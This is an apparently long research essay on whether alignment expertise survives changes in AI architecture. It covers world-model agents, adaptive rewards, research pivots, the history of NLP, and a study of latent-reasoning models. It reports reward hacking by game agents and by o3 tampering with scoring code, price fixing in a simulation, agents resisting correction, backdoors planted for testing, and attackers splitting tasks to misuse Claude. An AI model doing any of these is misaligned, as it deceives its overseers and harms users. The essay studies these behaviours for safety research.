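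Another difficulty is that the cost in LeCun's equation is a weighted sum, so other terms can outweigh a guardrail. If breaking a rule adds 50 to the total cost but lowers other terms by 60, the planner breaks the rule. The configurator also sets the weights, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun partly anticipates this when he warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. Developers could instead discard every plan predicted to cross a limit, but the agent would still be checking predictions rather than actual outcomes.

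The two positions seem to apply to different kinds of guardrail. A developer can write "move slowly when a person is within a metre", and sensors can check it. Rules like this make cars and aircraft safe, and LeCun's confidence is reasonable for a household robot. Byrnes's objection is strongest for agents capable enough to need rules that no sensor can check, such as "don't deceive anyone". LeCun's paper gives no method for writing such rules.

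Readers suggested fixes. One pointed out that the cost would take the agent's internal state as input, not raw video, and that separate networks might translate that state into words. Byrnes answered that this makes the rating harder, since the state mixes what the agent sees with how it thinks about it. The state also changes as the agent learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed. The reader proposed letting the upper levels of the world model learn so slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, that people could keep track. That would give up much of the benefit of continual learning.

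*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that collects replies to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, because finding its flaws is good practice for judging alignment proposals that AI systems write.

Byrnes still thinks that developers could build in something like human social instincts. He guesses that the relevant part of the brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode to describe, but nobody knows what those lines are.

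### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose a related kind of agent. They think that human data is running out as a source of progress and that future agents will learn mostly from their own actions over months or years. Such an agent might plan with a world model and reason in a form more efficient than human language. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of its answers. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

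A single fixed measurement would make a poor goal, so they suggest a reward that adapts. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum,

r = Σᵢ θᵢ gᵢ,

where the gᵢ are measurements and the θᵢ are weights. The agent learns to maximise r, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton argue that this allows people to correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set each other, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

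Byrnes agrees with much of their forecast but not with their remedy. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. In his view, adjusting the weights on different measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something terrible when a capable agent maximises it. Adding the user's satisfaction gives the agent one more thing to manipulate.

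Byrnes has not proved that every combination is bad, but he invites people to propose a reward and offers to show how an agent could exploit it. Silver and Sutton offer a sketch without an experiment. Silver said in a podcast that he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and had earlier questioned in a talk why people already fear systems that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves reason in their paper about future agents from the agents' algorithms, and that others can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

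Byrnes also thinks that experience with language models, which get their kindness by imitating people, misleads researchers about these agents. An agent that learns from experience can watch people being kind and learn only how kindness works and what it achieves. A chatbot's friendliness is some evidence of a friendly disposition, with caveats, but he thinks the same friendliness in such an agent would be almost no evidence.

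Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes largely about timing. They assume that people will notice a bad reward and change it while the agent still lets them. Byrnes accepts that this works now. Developers train an agent, see it do something silly, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep producing better products for some time. He thinks it will stop working once an agent can plan around being corrected, because the agent will then treat correction as an obstacle.

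One reader replied that companies will have to solve reward problems anyway to make very capable agents, which would give alignment researchers the tools they need. Byrnes doubts that fixes for today's models will carry over. He also considers rewarding agents only for short-term results, such as a user's fitness over the next hour. That would remove much of the motive for seizing control, but it would also remove the long-range planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive.

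## What earlier changes of method did to researchers' expertise

Byrnes doubts that today's fixes will carry over, but nobody can check this until much more capable agents exist. Researchers have changed subject or method many times before, though, and there are citation records, interviews and arguments about what stayed useful. One of these changes happened within alignment, whose early practical work was on game-playing agents and simulated robots.

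### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured how well scientists' work does when they move away from their earlier subjects. They used 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by people with at least five publications, and 1.8 million patents. For each paper they counted which journals its references came from, and compared the result with the journals the same author had cited over the previous three years. If u and v are the two sets of counts, with one number for each journal, the size of the pivot is

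pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

An author who keeps citing the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one who cites only journals that are new to them scores 1.

A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Across 1.3 million papers from 2010, a straight-line fit gives a hit rate of about 9% with no pivot and about 2% with a complete one. Hill and colleagues also estimated that scientists who switched from one of 22 broad fields to another lost about 40% of their chance of a hit.

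Part of the gap comes from differences between the researchers who pivot and those who don't. The penalty for a complete pivot fell from 7.5 percentage points to 4.1 when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, and to 3.1 when they also compared within the same journal.

To get closer to cause and effect, they looked at 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction gave scientists who had built on the paper, but hadn't written it, a sudden reason to change direction. Among the 18,505 who had cited such a paper more than once, pivots grew by 0.037 compared with similar scientists, and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Dividing the fall in hit rate by the growth in pivots gives a penalty of 19 percentage points for a complete pivot, which is implausible for a rate that starts near 9%. The retractions probably hurt these scientists in other ways too, for instance by making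 readers doubt their earlier papers.

It isn't clear that the penalty for changing fields comes from lost expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes who switched disciplines, and they have little expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, which suggests that trust and connections matter a lot. The switchers who got in were still less likely to graduate.

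Evidence is mixed on whether experience reduces the penalty for switching. In one of Hill and colleagues' comparisons, the penalty grew slightly with each year of a career. In another, which followed individuals with equal publication rates, it was largest for people in their first three years. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched less than others in their first 12 years and more than others after that. This is a correlation, and young scientists may switch because their first topic is going badly.

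These averages are a poor guide to any single field, especially computer science. Hill and colleagues found a penalty in 93.5% of 153 fields, but the three largest exceptions are all subfields of computing. They suspect the measure is at fault, because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so researchers who keep to one subject and cite the latest conference papers seem to be making large pivots. Alignment researchers publish mostly at conferences, as preprints and on forums, and the database doesn't include forum posts.

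The measure also can't detect a loss shared by a whole field. By definition, 5% of the papers in each field and year are hits, so if a whole field moved to a new architecture at once, the average hit rate would stay at 5% however much knowledge its members had lost. The closest case is the pandemic, when scientists from many fields took up COVID-19 in the same year. Among their COVID-19 papers, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in only 59.5% of fields, against 89.5% for other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 samples were smaller, so some of the difference may be noise, but it fits the idea that a pivot lowers impact less when many others pivot at the same time.

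### What language researchers lost and kept

In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that large language models were the second shock to the whole field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The first came in 2005, when Franz Och of Google presented a translation system that used well over a trillion words of text. Its language model was an n-gram model, which estimates the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur. Och's results improved steadily with more data, and researchers in the audience feared that their work had become irrelevant.

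Much of the expertise of natural language processing (NLP) researchers lost its use when methods changed. For decades they had built systems in stages, with one component to label nouns and verbs and another to work out the grammar, and had designed by hand the features of a sentence that each component should use. In translation, many tried to add grammar or meaning to statistical systems, an effort that Saphra and colleagues write led to no lasting inventions. Google's statistical translator was still a lookup table of phrases when neural networks replaced it in 2016, and research on statistical translation soon faded.

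Expertise in evaluation survived much better. The standard score for translations, called BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. Researchers noticed early that it might favour systems that assembled translations from phrases, since both relied on short word sequences, and that it didn't always agree with human judges. The problem of misleading scores came back with large language models, whose benchmark scores rise when the test questions have leaked into the training text.

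Human judges turned out to be unreliable too. In translation contests, their comparisons of pairs of systems often did not produce a consistent ranking. They also tended to reward fluent text over accurate text. Saphra and colleagues say that the field is now rediscovering both problems, because developers train chat assistants on the same kind of ratings.

Knowledge of data also kept its value. Och's system worked only between Arabic and English, and for most other languages the obstacle was a lack of text. Researchers collected parliamentary records and translated Bibles, and assembled Haitian Creole material soon after the earthquake in Haiti. This work continues because translation software still can't handle most of the world's estimated 7,000 languages.

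The shock also helped a few researchers whose work had been out of fashion. A translation system used a neural network as its language model in 2006, but the idea spread only about eight years later. The encoder–decoder design, in which one network reads the sentence and another writes the translation, dates from 1997, and researchers revived it in 2013. Its success depended on graphics chips that could train large networks cheaply. An expert in 2005 could hardly have predicted which neglected line of work would succeed.

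The second shock began in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the years that followed. Their first judgements of the transformer were often wrong. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled that his research team dismissed transformers as "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how language works, but says he hadn't realised how well a conceptually wrong model could do with enough data.

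When Chris Callison-Burch got early access to GPT-3 in 2020, he tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He estimated that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. McCoy said that a rival's paper would normally eliminate one project, but ChatGPT later eliminated entire types of research. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on classifying sentences as positive or negative, and now finds such questions peripheral. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student at the University of Pennsylvania, knew nobody who left, but he noticed people stalling and growing cynical.

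These researchers' knowledge of testing held up better than their expectations about what would work. Potts set out to show that GPT-3 was a party trick by giving it logic questions, but after several tries he had to tell his group that he had been wrong. Sam Bowman, who checked entries for a public benchmark, noticed that the best results increasingly came from old or simple ideas at a larger scale, and he concluded earlier than many colleagues that scaling would keep working. In late 2023 Yejin Choi showed that leading GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers.

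Bowman now works at Anthropic, and Julian Michael, who also worked on NLP in those years, calls himself an alignment researcher, so some of the expertise that survived went directly into alignment. Anna Rogers, a linguist in Copenhagen, disagrees that NLP went through a revolution. She thinks its central idea, learning from a great deal of text in the hope that this helps with something else, has been in place since 2013. On her view, that idea stayed the same when the architecture changed, so researchers who understood it had less to relearn.

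### From game-playing agents to chat assistants

Alignment research also changed its subject at about the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and co-authors published in 2016, used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess because it earned its reward for seeing no mess. Few people then expected alignment researchers to soon spend most of their time on systems that write text.

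The best-known example of specification gaming also dates from 2016. Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. In a later example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on another, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the brick upside down instead. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public list of such cases in 2018.

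Researchers' intuition that a system will exploit any gap between the score and the purpose of a task survived the move to language models very well. In June 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, the model was supposed to make a program run faster, but it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timing so that its work looked fast. It cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts at METR's more general software tasks, where it usually couldn't see how the scoring worked. Another example is from 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in its simulated business.

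One common explanation of the boat's behavior, that the agent gamed its reward out of ignorance, did not carry over to language models. The agent had no idea what a race was, so it was natural for anyone who had learned about gaming from small agents to blame ignorance, and to expect that a system which understood people's wishes would mostly respect them. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether a solution of this kind matched what the user had intended, it answered no every time. The information was available to the model, and it cheated anyway. Some writers had warned of this early on, including Rob Bensinger in a 2013 post titled *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*.

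Researchers also had to revise what they inferred from a single case of misbehavior. The CoastRunners agent could only play CoastRunners, so its looping in the lagoon was no evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. But work on emergent misalignment found that a language model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave worse in unrelated conversations. If frontier systems stopped learning from human text, misbehavior might no longer spread this way, and researchers might again be right to treat a failure as specific to its task. If Byrnes is right that agents with coded objectives will bring back the old failures, a good deal of knowledge from 2016 would also become useful again.

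Learning from human preferences moved across even more directly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and co-authors wanted to teach simulated robots behaviours that are hard to define in code, such as a backflip. They showed a person two short clips of the robot and asked which was better. A network, the reward model, then learned to give each clip a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

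If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot learned to earn high scores from this model. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach it a backflip.

A few years later, developers used the same method to train chat assistants, with written replies in place of clips. The method's failures carried over. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and co-authors at OpenAI trained a language model on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. The judges liked the results, but the team suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb that copying happened to satisfy.

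OpenAI had a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A researcher who remembered the robot hand would have known to ask whether users were rating how helpful the answers were or only how helpful they seemed.

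The cycles that translation researchers found in rankings can also affect reward models. If judges prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Its scores are therefore a compromise, and nothing in them shows that the judges had no consistent preference. People who had run translation contests knew about such cycles by 2012, several years before anyone trained a chat assistant this way. Their knowledge was useful but belonged to another research community, and Saphra and colleagues describe the lesson as one the field has had to relearn.

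However, the method had less to do in language models. The simulated robots began with random movement and learned everything else from the comparisons. A language model can already write many kinds of reply before the first comparison, so the comparisons mainly shift which kind it writes. An intuition from the robot work about how many comparisons a behaviour needs would be of little use for an assistant.

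### From image networks to transformers

Interpretability researchers made a similar move, from networks that classify images to networks that generate text. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image network had learned. Its early layers detected edges, and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and co-authors proposed studying such networks as circuits, in which simple features combine into more complex ones. In one example, detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies fed into a detector for whole cars.

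Where transformers use attention, image networks of that time mostly used convolution, an operation that combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture. The general ideas travelled, but researchers had to rebuild most of the methods:

| Idea | In image networks | In language transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Often single neurons, which researchers examined by generating the picture that excited them most | Directions across many neurons, which researchers examine through the texts that activate them |
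| Neurons with several unrelated meanings | Known, for example one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars | Common enough to make single neurons a poor unit of study |
| Circuits | Weights between neighbouring layers | Attention heads that move information between words, together with the small networks in each layer |
| Maps of what the network "looks at" | Heat maps over the picture | Attention patterns over the words |

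The first row shows why a method can fail even when the idea behind it survives. A program can adjust a picture's pixels in small steps until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because nothing lies halfway between one word and another, so researchers needed a different way to find out what a feature meant.

In the last row, a warning from work on image models carried over to language models, but too late to prevent a similar problem. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors found that scrambling a network's weights barely changed some popular heat maps for images, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned. Meanwhile, researchers were reading attention patterns in language models as explanations. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could often produce the same prediction,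 and a dispute followed that Barez and colleagues compare to the earlier one about heat maps.

Researchers also needed some wholly new ideas to understand transformers. An induction head, which a team at Anthropic described in 2022, is an attention head that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and copies whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Nobody could have learned about this from image networks. The ways of describing circuits in transformers also don't apply directly to convolutional networks, where the idea of a circuit began, according to Barez and colleagues, who add that large studies of modern image networks remain rare.

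Some of the most useful knowledge came from older research. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, build on work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Recent studies of circuits in large models resemble studies from early in that decade that extracted step-by-step rules from small recurrent networks. Methods also carried over to state-space models, starting with the tuned lens and steering. This transfer was smaller, and it was quicker because those models, like transformers, write text from left to right.

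### Whose experience the cases record

All these histories probably make the outcomes for individual researchers look better than they were. Sparse coding came back after decades and the encoder–decoder after 16 years, but an idea can return without the people who understood it. A student who spent five years on grammar for translation around 2010 gained nothing when someone else's neglected network succeeded in 2014. The cases show that a field's knowledge can survive in its literature, but not that an expert's knowledge stays useful during a career.

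The people who gave these accounts are also a selected group. Quanta Magazine quotes some former NLP researchers, but most of its sources are professors, founders or staff at leading companies, and they were recalling events from up to eight years earlier. Saphra and colleagues' account of the 2005 talk relies on the memory of one member of the team, who was there. They wrote partly to reassure anxious colleagues, and they warn that history doesn't always repeat itself. In alignment, Amodei, Clark and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic. Their careers show that people could carry expertise from agents and image networks to language models, but not how many others tried and failed.

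Large samples don't fully solve this problem. Hill and colleagues included only people with at least five publications, so their data omit researchers who gave up early because their method had fallen out of use. The choice of examples also matters. Specification gaming is famous because it turned up again in language models, but nobody keeps a public list of the alignment intuitions from 2016 that stopped being useful, and such a list might be long.

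No published study seems to have measured how well alignment researchers' expertise carried over from agents to language models, or how well it carries over to newer architectures. Such a study wouldn't be very hard to run. A team could plan matching experiments on a transformer and on a state-space or diffusion model. Before running them, it could ask experienced alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers who have never worked on alignment to predict the results, with probabilities. If the alignment researchers predicted better than the others on the transformer but not on the new model, their advantage came from knowing transformers. Some of the material already exists, because many alignment researchers have published dated forecasts on public forums since before language models came to dominate the field.

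## Research habits that do not depend on the kind of model

Researchers who moved from game-playing agents to chat assistants had to replace many of their expectations but could keep some of their ways of checking results. A control experiment works the same way on a robot, a chatbot or a mouse. Such habits are the part of alignment expertise most likely to survive a change in how developers build AI. It is hard to tell which habits would survive, though, because almost everyone who practises them today does so on language models.

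### Six candidates

The table applies six habits to a chat assistant and to a robot that, like V-JEPA 2, chooses movements by predicting their results. The robot experiments illustrate what a researcher could do.

| Habit | Chat assistant | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the training objective rewards | Do people rate answers for being helpful or for seeming helpful? | Does the goal picture reward only moving the cup, or also matching the lighting? |
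| Run a control that could prove you wrong | Pad the prompt with filler, to see whether length alone changes the behaviour | Plan with a random cost, to see whether the robot still seems to avoid people |
| Intervene to separate a pattern from its cause | Remove the refusal direction and count refusals | Swap in a second world model and see whether the plan changes |
| Suspect that the system recognises the test | Take the signs of a test out of the prompt | Move the robot from the laboratory to an ordinary kitchen |
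| Build a system with a known fault and see whether your method finds it | Train it to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears | Train its critic to overvalue one corner of the room |
| Write the prediction down first | The same | The same |

None of the six habits needs a model that writes from left to right, reasons in readable text, learned from human writing or answers questions. Fixed weights matter more, because a fair comparison starts both runs from the same state, and an agent that learns from every test is slightly different in the next one. Researchers can get round this by testing saved copies, but outsiders who can't copy the agent have no clean way to run a control.

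Continual learning also makes it harder to work out what the objective rewards. In the simulated refund case, nobody had written down what customers' ratings would reward. Researchers can still ask the question, but they have to study users as well as read code to answer it.

Any capable system might recognise a test, but researchers usually look for evidence of this in a language model's chain of thought. OpenAI, for example, looks there for remarks about graders when it measures metagaming. If a system doesn't reason in text, researchers have to compare its behaviour in two situations that differ only in how much they look like a test. To do this, they need a good guess about what would reveal a test to that system, since an oddly worded request that might alert a language model means nothing to a robot.

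Researchers have already planted faults in systems other than transformers. Paulo and colleagues, for example, trained Mamba and RWKV models to give wrong answers on cue. The weakness of this habit is that a planted fault may differ from one that arises by itself. Nobody knows whether the difference would be larger or smaller in a new architecture.

Writing down predictions before an experiment takes little effort, and it is most useful with an unfamiliar system, because a researcher with no settled expectations can find a plausible explanation for nearly any result after seeing it.

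### Testing claims about reasoning in vectors

Models that reason in vectors leave researchers no text to read, so they are a hard test for these habits. COCONUT and CODI both produce a short series of vectors, called latent thoughts, before they answer. Each thought becomes part of the input for the next:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is one run of the network, hₜ is the new thought, and g either leaves the thought unchanged or applies a learned conversion before it goes back into the network.

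Researchers had looked inside these models and found what seemed to be reasoning. Hao and co-authors reported in 2025 that their model, COCONUT, solved graph puzzles by something like breadth-first search, keeping several routes open at once and gradually dropping the bad ones. Shen and co-authors decoded correct intermediate results from the thoughts of their model, CODI, and concluded that the thoughts served as a scratchpad for arithmetic.

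Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether latent reasoning really caused these patterns. They started from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and compared six versions of it, each built to rule something in or out:

| Version | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | Feeds its thoughts back in; training replaces written steps with thoughts in stages | The claim about search |
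| CODI | Feeds its thoughts back in; training compresses written reasoning into them | The claim about a scratchpad |
| Pause model | Same stages as COCONUT, but learned filler tokens take the place of the thoughts | Whether the feedback matters |
| Shuffled COCONUT | Feeds its thoughts back in, but 30% of training steps come from the wrong stage | Whether the order of training matters |
| Written reasoning | Ordinary chain of thought | Whether ordinary training produces the pattern |
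| Base model | No training on the task | Whether the measuring method produces the pattern by itself |

Aswal and colleagues trained one model for graph puzzles and another for arithmetic. In the puzzles, the model follows a chain of statements of the form "every A is a B" to the right target. The arithmetic task consists of 1,319 school word problems.

#### The search pattern

They interrupted each model after a given number of thoughts, made it begin an answer with "Every", and measured the probability it gave each candidate for the next link. After each further thought, they looked one link deeper into the graph. A model that searches should at first spread its probability over several candidates and later concentrate it on those that lead to the target. They reasoned that if the feedback caused this pattern, it should be stronger in COCONUT than in the pause model.

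In the table, "spread" is 1 if a model assigns every candidate the same probability and 0 if it assigns all the probability to one. The other columns give the share of puzzles in which the top candidate led to the target.

| Version | Correct at the start | Correct after four thoughts | Spread at the start | Spread after four thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 63.8% | 92.9% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
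| Pause model | 65.1% | 97.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled COCONUT | 90.7% | 70.9% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 64.4% | 78.6% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Written reasoning | 84.2% | 70.3% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Base model | 81.3% | 57.7% | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The pause model, which has no feedback, shows the pattern at least as clearly as COCONUT. Shuffled COCONUT has the feedback and shows the reverse. The pattern in GPT-2 therefore seems to come from training in stages.

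Such a measure can easily mislead. The base model scored 81.3% because it ranked a good candidate first in most puzzles, but at that point it gave all the candidates together a probability of only 0.07. It was very unlikely to name any of them, and Aswal and colleagues don't count this as a search. The figures after four thoughts are also less certain than those at the start, because only 182 of the 500 test puzzles go deep enough, compared with 461 at the start.

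#### The scratchpad pattern

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens to turn the thoughts into words and counted how often a thought decoded to a correct intermediate result. They repeated the whole study on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model. The table shows the decoding results and each model's accuracy on the problems.

| Version | GPT-2: thoughts that decode correctly | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: thoughts that decode correctly | Llama: accuracy |
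|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| COCONUT | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Pause model | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Shuffled COCONUT | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

Models with more decodable thoughts are not more accurate, which is evidence against those thoughts being a working scratchpad. Among the trained GPT-2 versions, the pause model has the most decodable thoughts and the lowest accuracy. Among the four Llama versions with thought positions, shuffled COCONUT has the least decodable thoughts and the best accuracy. The base Llama model, which was not trained on the task or on latent thoughts, matches CODI for decodable thoughts but solves few of the problems.

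The Llama base model's score may partly reflect chance. Intermediate results in school math problems are often small numbers, and a model that has just processed a question full of numbers is likely to have some small numbers available. Measuring how much chance contributes requires a control, which the original reports lacked.

In GPT-2, CODI's thoughts alternated between readable and unreadable. About 75% decoded correctly in the first position, 0.5% in the second and 73% in the third. Earlier researchers thought the model was alternating between storing and calculating. But the model trained on written reasoning showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and CODI's strict alternation disappeared in Llama. Aswal and colleagues think the pattern has more to do with the model family than with latent reasoning.

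Aswal and colleagues also measured how much of a model's attention goes to its thoughts when it begins to answer. Even in the base and written-reasoning versions, which had never learned to use thought positions, much of the attention went to those positions once they forced them in.

#### Taking the thoughts away

Aswal and colleagues then intervened by removing the thoughts and counting how many problems each model still solved. On the graph puzzles, accuracy barely changed for COCONUT, which went from 98.0% to 97.8%. The only clear loss in either model family was for shuffled COCONUT in GPT-2, which fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. So COCONUT's search pattern appeared in a task it could solve almost as well without its thoughts.

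Arithmetic was different:

| Version | GPT-2: with thoughts | GPT-2: without | Llama: with thoughts | Llama: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | about 25% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| COCONUT | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Pause model | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Shuffled COCONUT | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

Most models did worse in this test when their thoughts were removed, although shuffled COCONUT in GPT-2 did better. The pause model in Llama lost nearly all its performance, even though its "thoughts" are filler tokens. A drop like that may show only that the model performs badly on an unfamiliar format, which is a general risk when researchers remove something a model has always had.

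Removal can mislead in the other direction too. Networks often have several ways to reach an answer, and when one disappears another can take over. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and copied some of the activations from the first run into the second. They scored how far this restored the first answer:

recovery = 1 − D(with copying) / D(without copying)

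D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's predictions on the first question. A recovery of 1 means copying fully restored the first answer, and 0 means it had no effect. On the graph puzzles, copying the activations at the question's own words restored about nine tenths of the original behaviour in GPT-2, and copying the thoughts restored none. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together worked best for COCONUT, shuffled COCONUT and CODI. In Llama it worked well only for CODI.

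Aswal and colleagues argue from a further experiment that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. They found the few directions within each thought to which the answer was most sensitive (about 12 of 768 for COCONUT on the graph puzzles) and multiplied them by up to 100. Strong amplification changed the answers of COCONUT and the pause model more often than amplifying random directions did, even though removing the sensitive directions had no effect. The thoughts can therefore affect the answer, but multiplying part of a vector by 100 puts a network in a state it would never reach by itself, a risk the study lists among its limitations.

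#### What changed on a second model

In GPT-2, thoughts with little influence hardly changed from one step to the next, while influential ones did. On the graph puzzles, predicting that COCONUT's next thought would equal its last one explained 99% of the variation. A researcher could use how much the thoughts change as a rough guide to whether they matter.

The rule did not hold in Llama. COCONUT's arithmetic thoughts barely changed there either (the same guess explained 97% of the variation), but removing them cut its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Aswal and colleagues report in an appendix that the geometry does not track influence in Llama, although their abstract still states the link in general terms. Both models are small transformers trained on text, so a larger change of system could easily invalidate more findings.

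The study covers small models, six thoughts at a time and two tasks, so it can't show that latent reasoning models don't reason. CODI clearly uses its thoughts for arithmetic. The study does weaken the evidence that researchers can read what those thoughts contain, since a decoder can produce a correct number whether or not the model used it. Aswal and colleagues recommend first finding out which parts of a thought affect behaviour and then asking what those parts mean, which reverses the usual order. A researcher could follow that advice on any network, including one that doesn't process language.

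### Habits that only seem general

Researchers often ask a model why it did something and treat the answer as testimony. This requires a model that can report on itself in language. It also requires the model's words to mean what they would mean from a person, which depends on training on human writing. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* claims that language models have an advantage because developers can question them during training, but that advantage depends on both conditions.

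Even when both premises hold, a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable. Aswal and colleagues cite studies in which models' written reasoning did not accurately describe what had influenced them, and others in which steps that looked like a sudden insight had little effect on the answer. The habit of treating a model's words as behaviour, and comparing them with what the model does, depends on neither premise.

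Researchers can also slip back into treating words as testimony when they use an interpretability tool. When a decoder turns a vector into the number 24, they may naturally read that as the model reporting an intermediate result, which is more or less how the scratchpad claim arose. Aswal and colleagues mention a similar case with a newer decoder, the Jacobian lens, whose output suggested a strategy that interventions did not support. Some researchers hope to train translators that would put the activations of a non-language system into English. The sentences would come from the translator, so researchers would have to check them by changing the activations and watching what the system does.

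Changing a prompt and comparing the replies is one of the quickest experiments in alignment research. It requires a system that takes requests in language and whose weights and memory stay the same between prompts. If an agent remembers earlier conversations, asking it twenty versions of a question may change its answer to the last one. The more general habit is to restore the same saved state before each trial and change one input at a time. A researcher can do this with a robot that takes its goals as pictures, but can't tell that robot in words to imagine that nobody is watching.

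Prompting also tests only one model at a time. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) distinguishes models from systems, which may combine several models with databases, tools and code. Its example is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks, so that it never had the full context. A tester who sent Claude each task separately would have found nothing wrong with the replies.

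People also explain a system's behavior by the motives a person would have for it. This works only for models that learned their behavior from human writing, and persona research suggests that it works fairly well on today's assistants. It would mislead a researcher about a planning agent, or about the boat that went in circles in CoastRunners. A milder form of this habit is to explain a system by the method a person would use. Researchers labeled patterns "scratchpad", after the way people do sums, and "breadth-first search", after an algorithm programmers write, before anyone had tested what the patterns did.

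### Whether researchers can rerun the work

If only general research habits survived the shift, a good experimental biologist would already have half of what alignment researchers still knew, because controls, interventions and written predictions are used throughout science. The habits more particular to alignment are suspecting that a system will exploit its objective or recognise when it is being tested, and deliberately planting faults. Researchers disagree about how much else would be worth keeping.

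Some expect most of today's work to carry over. They argue that a published experiment is largely a method others can reuse. For example, a test of whether the effects of training on bad examples spread to other behaviour could be repeated on a new system, and language models that write code could do much of the labour. They also think working on language models teaches researchers which questions matter for powerful AI in general. Much of the work on controlling untrustworthy AI depends only on the AI being a program running on a computer.

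Interpretability may also carry over, for two reasons. An AI with broad knowledge needs only a little of it at any moment, so splitting its activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once, should help researchers understand it whatever its architecture. Different systems that learn about the same world may also represent it in similar ways.

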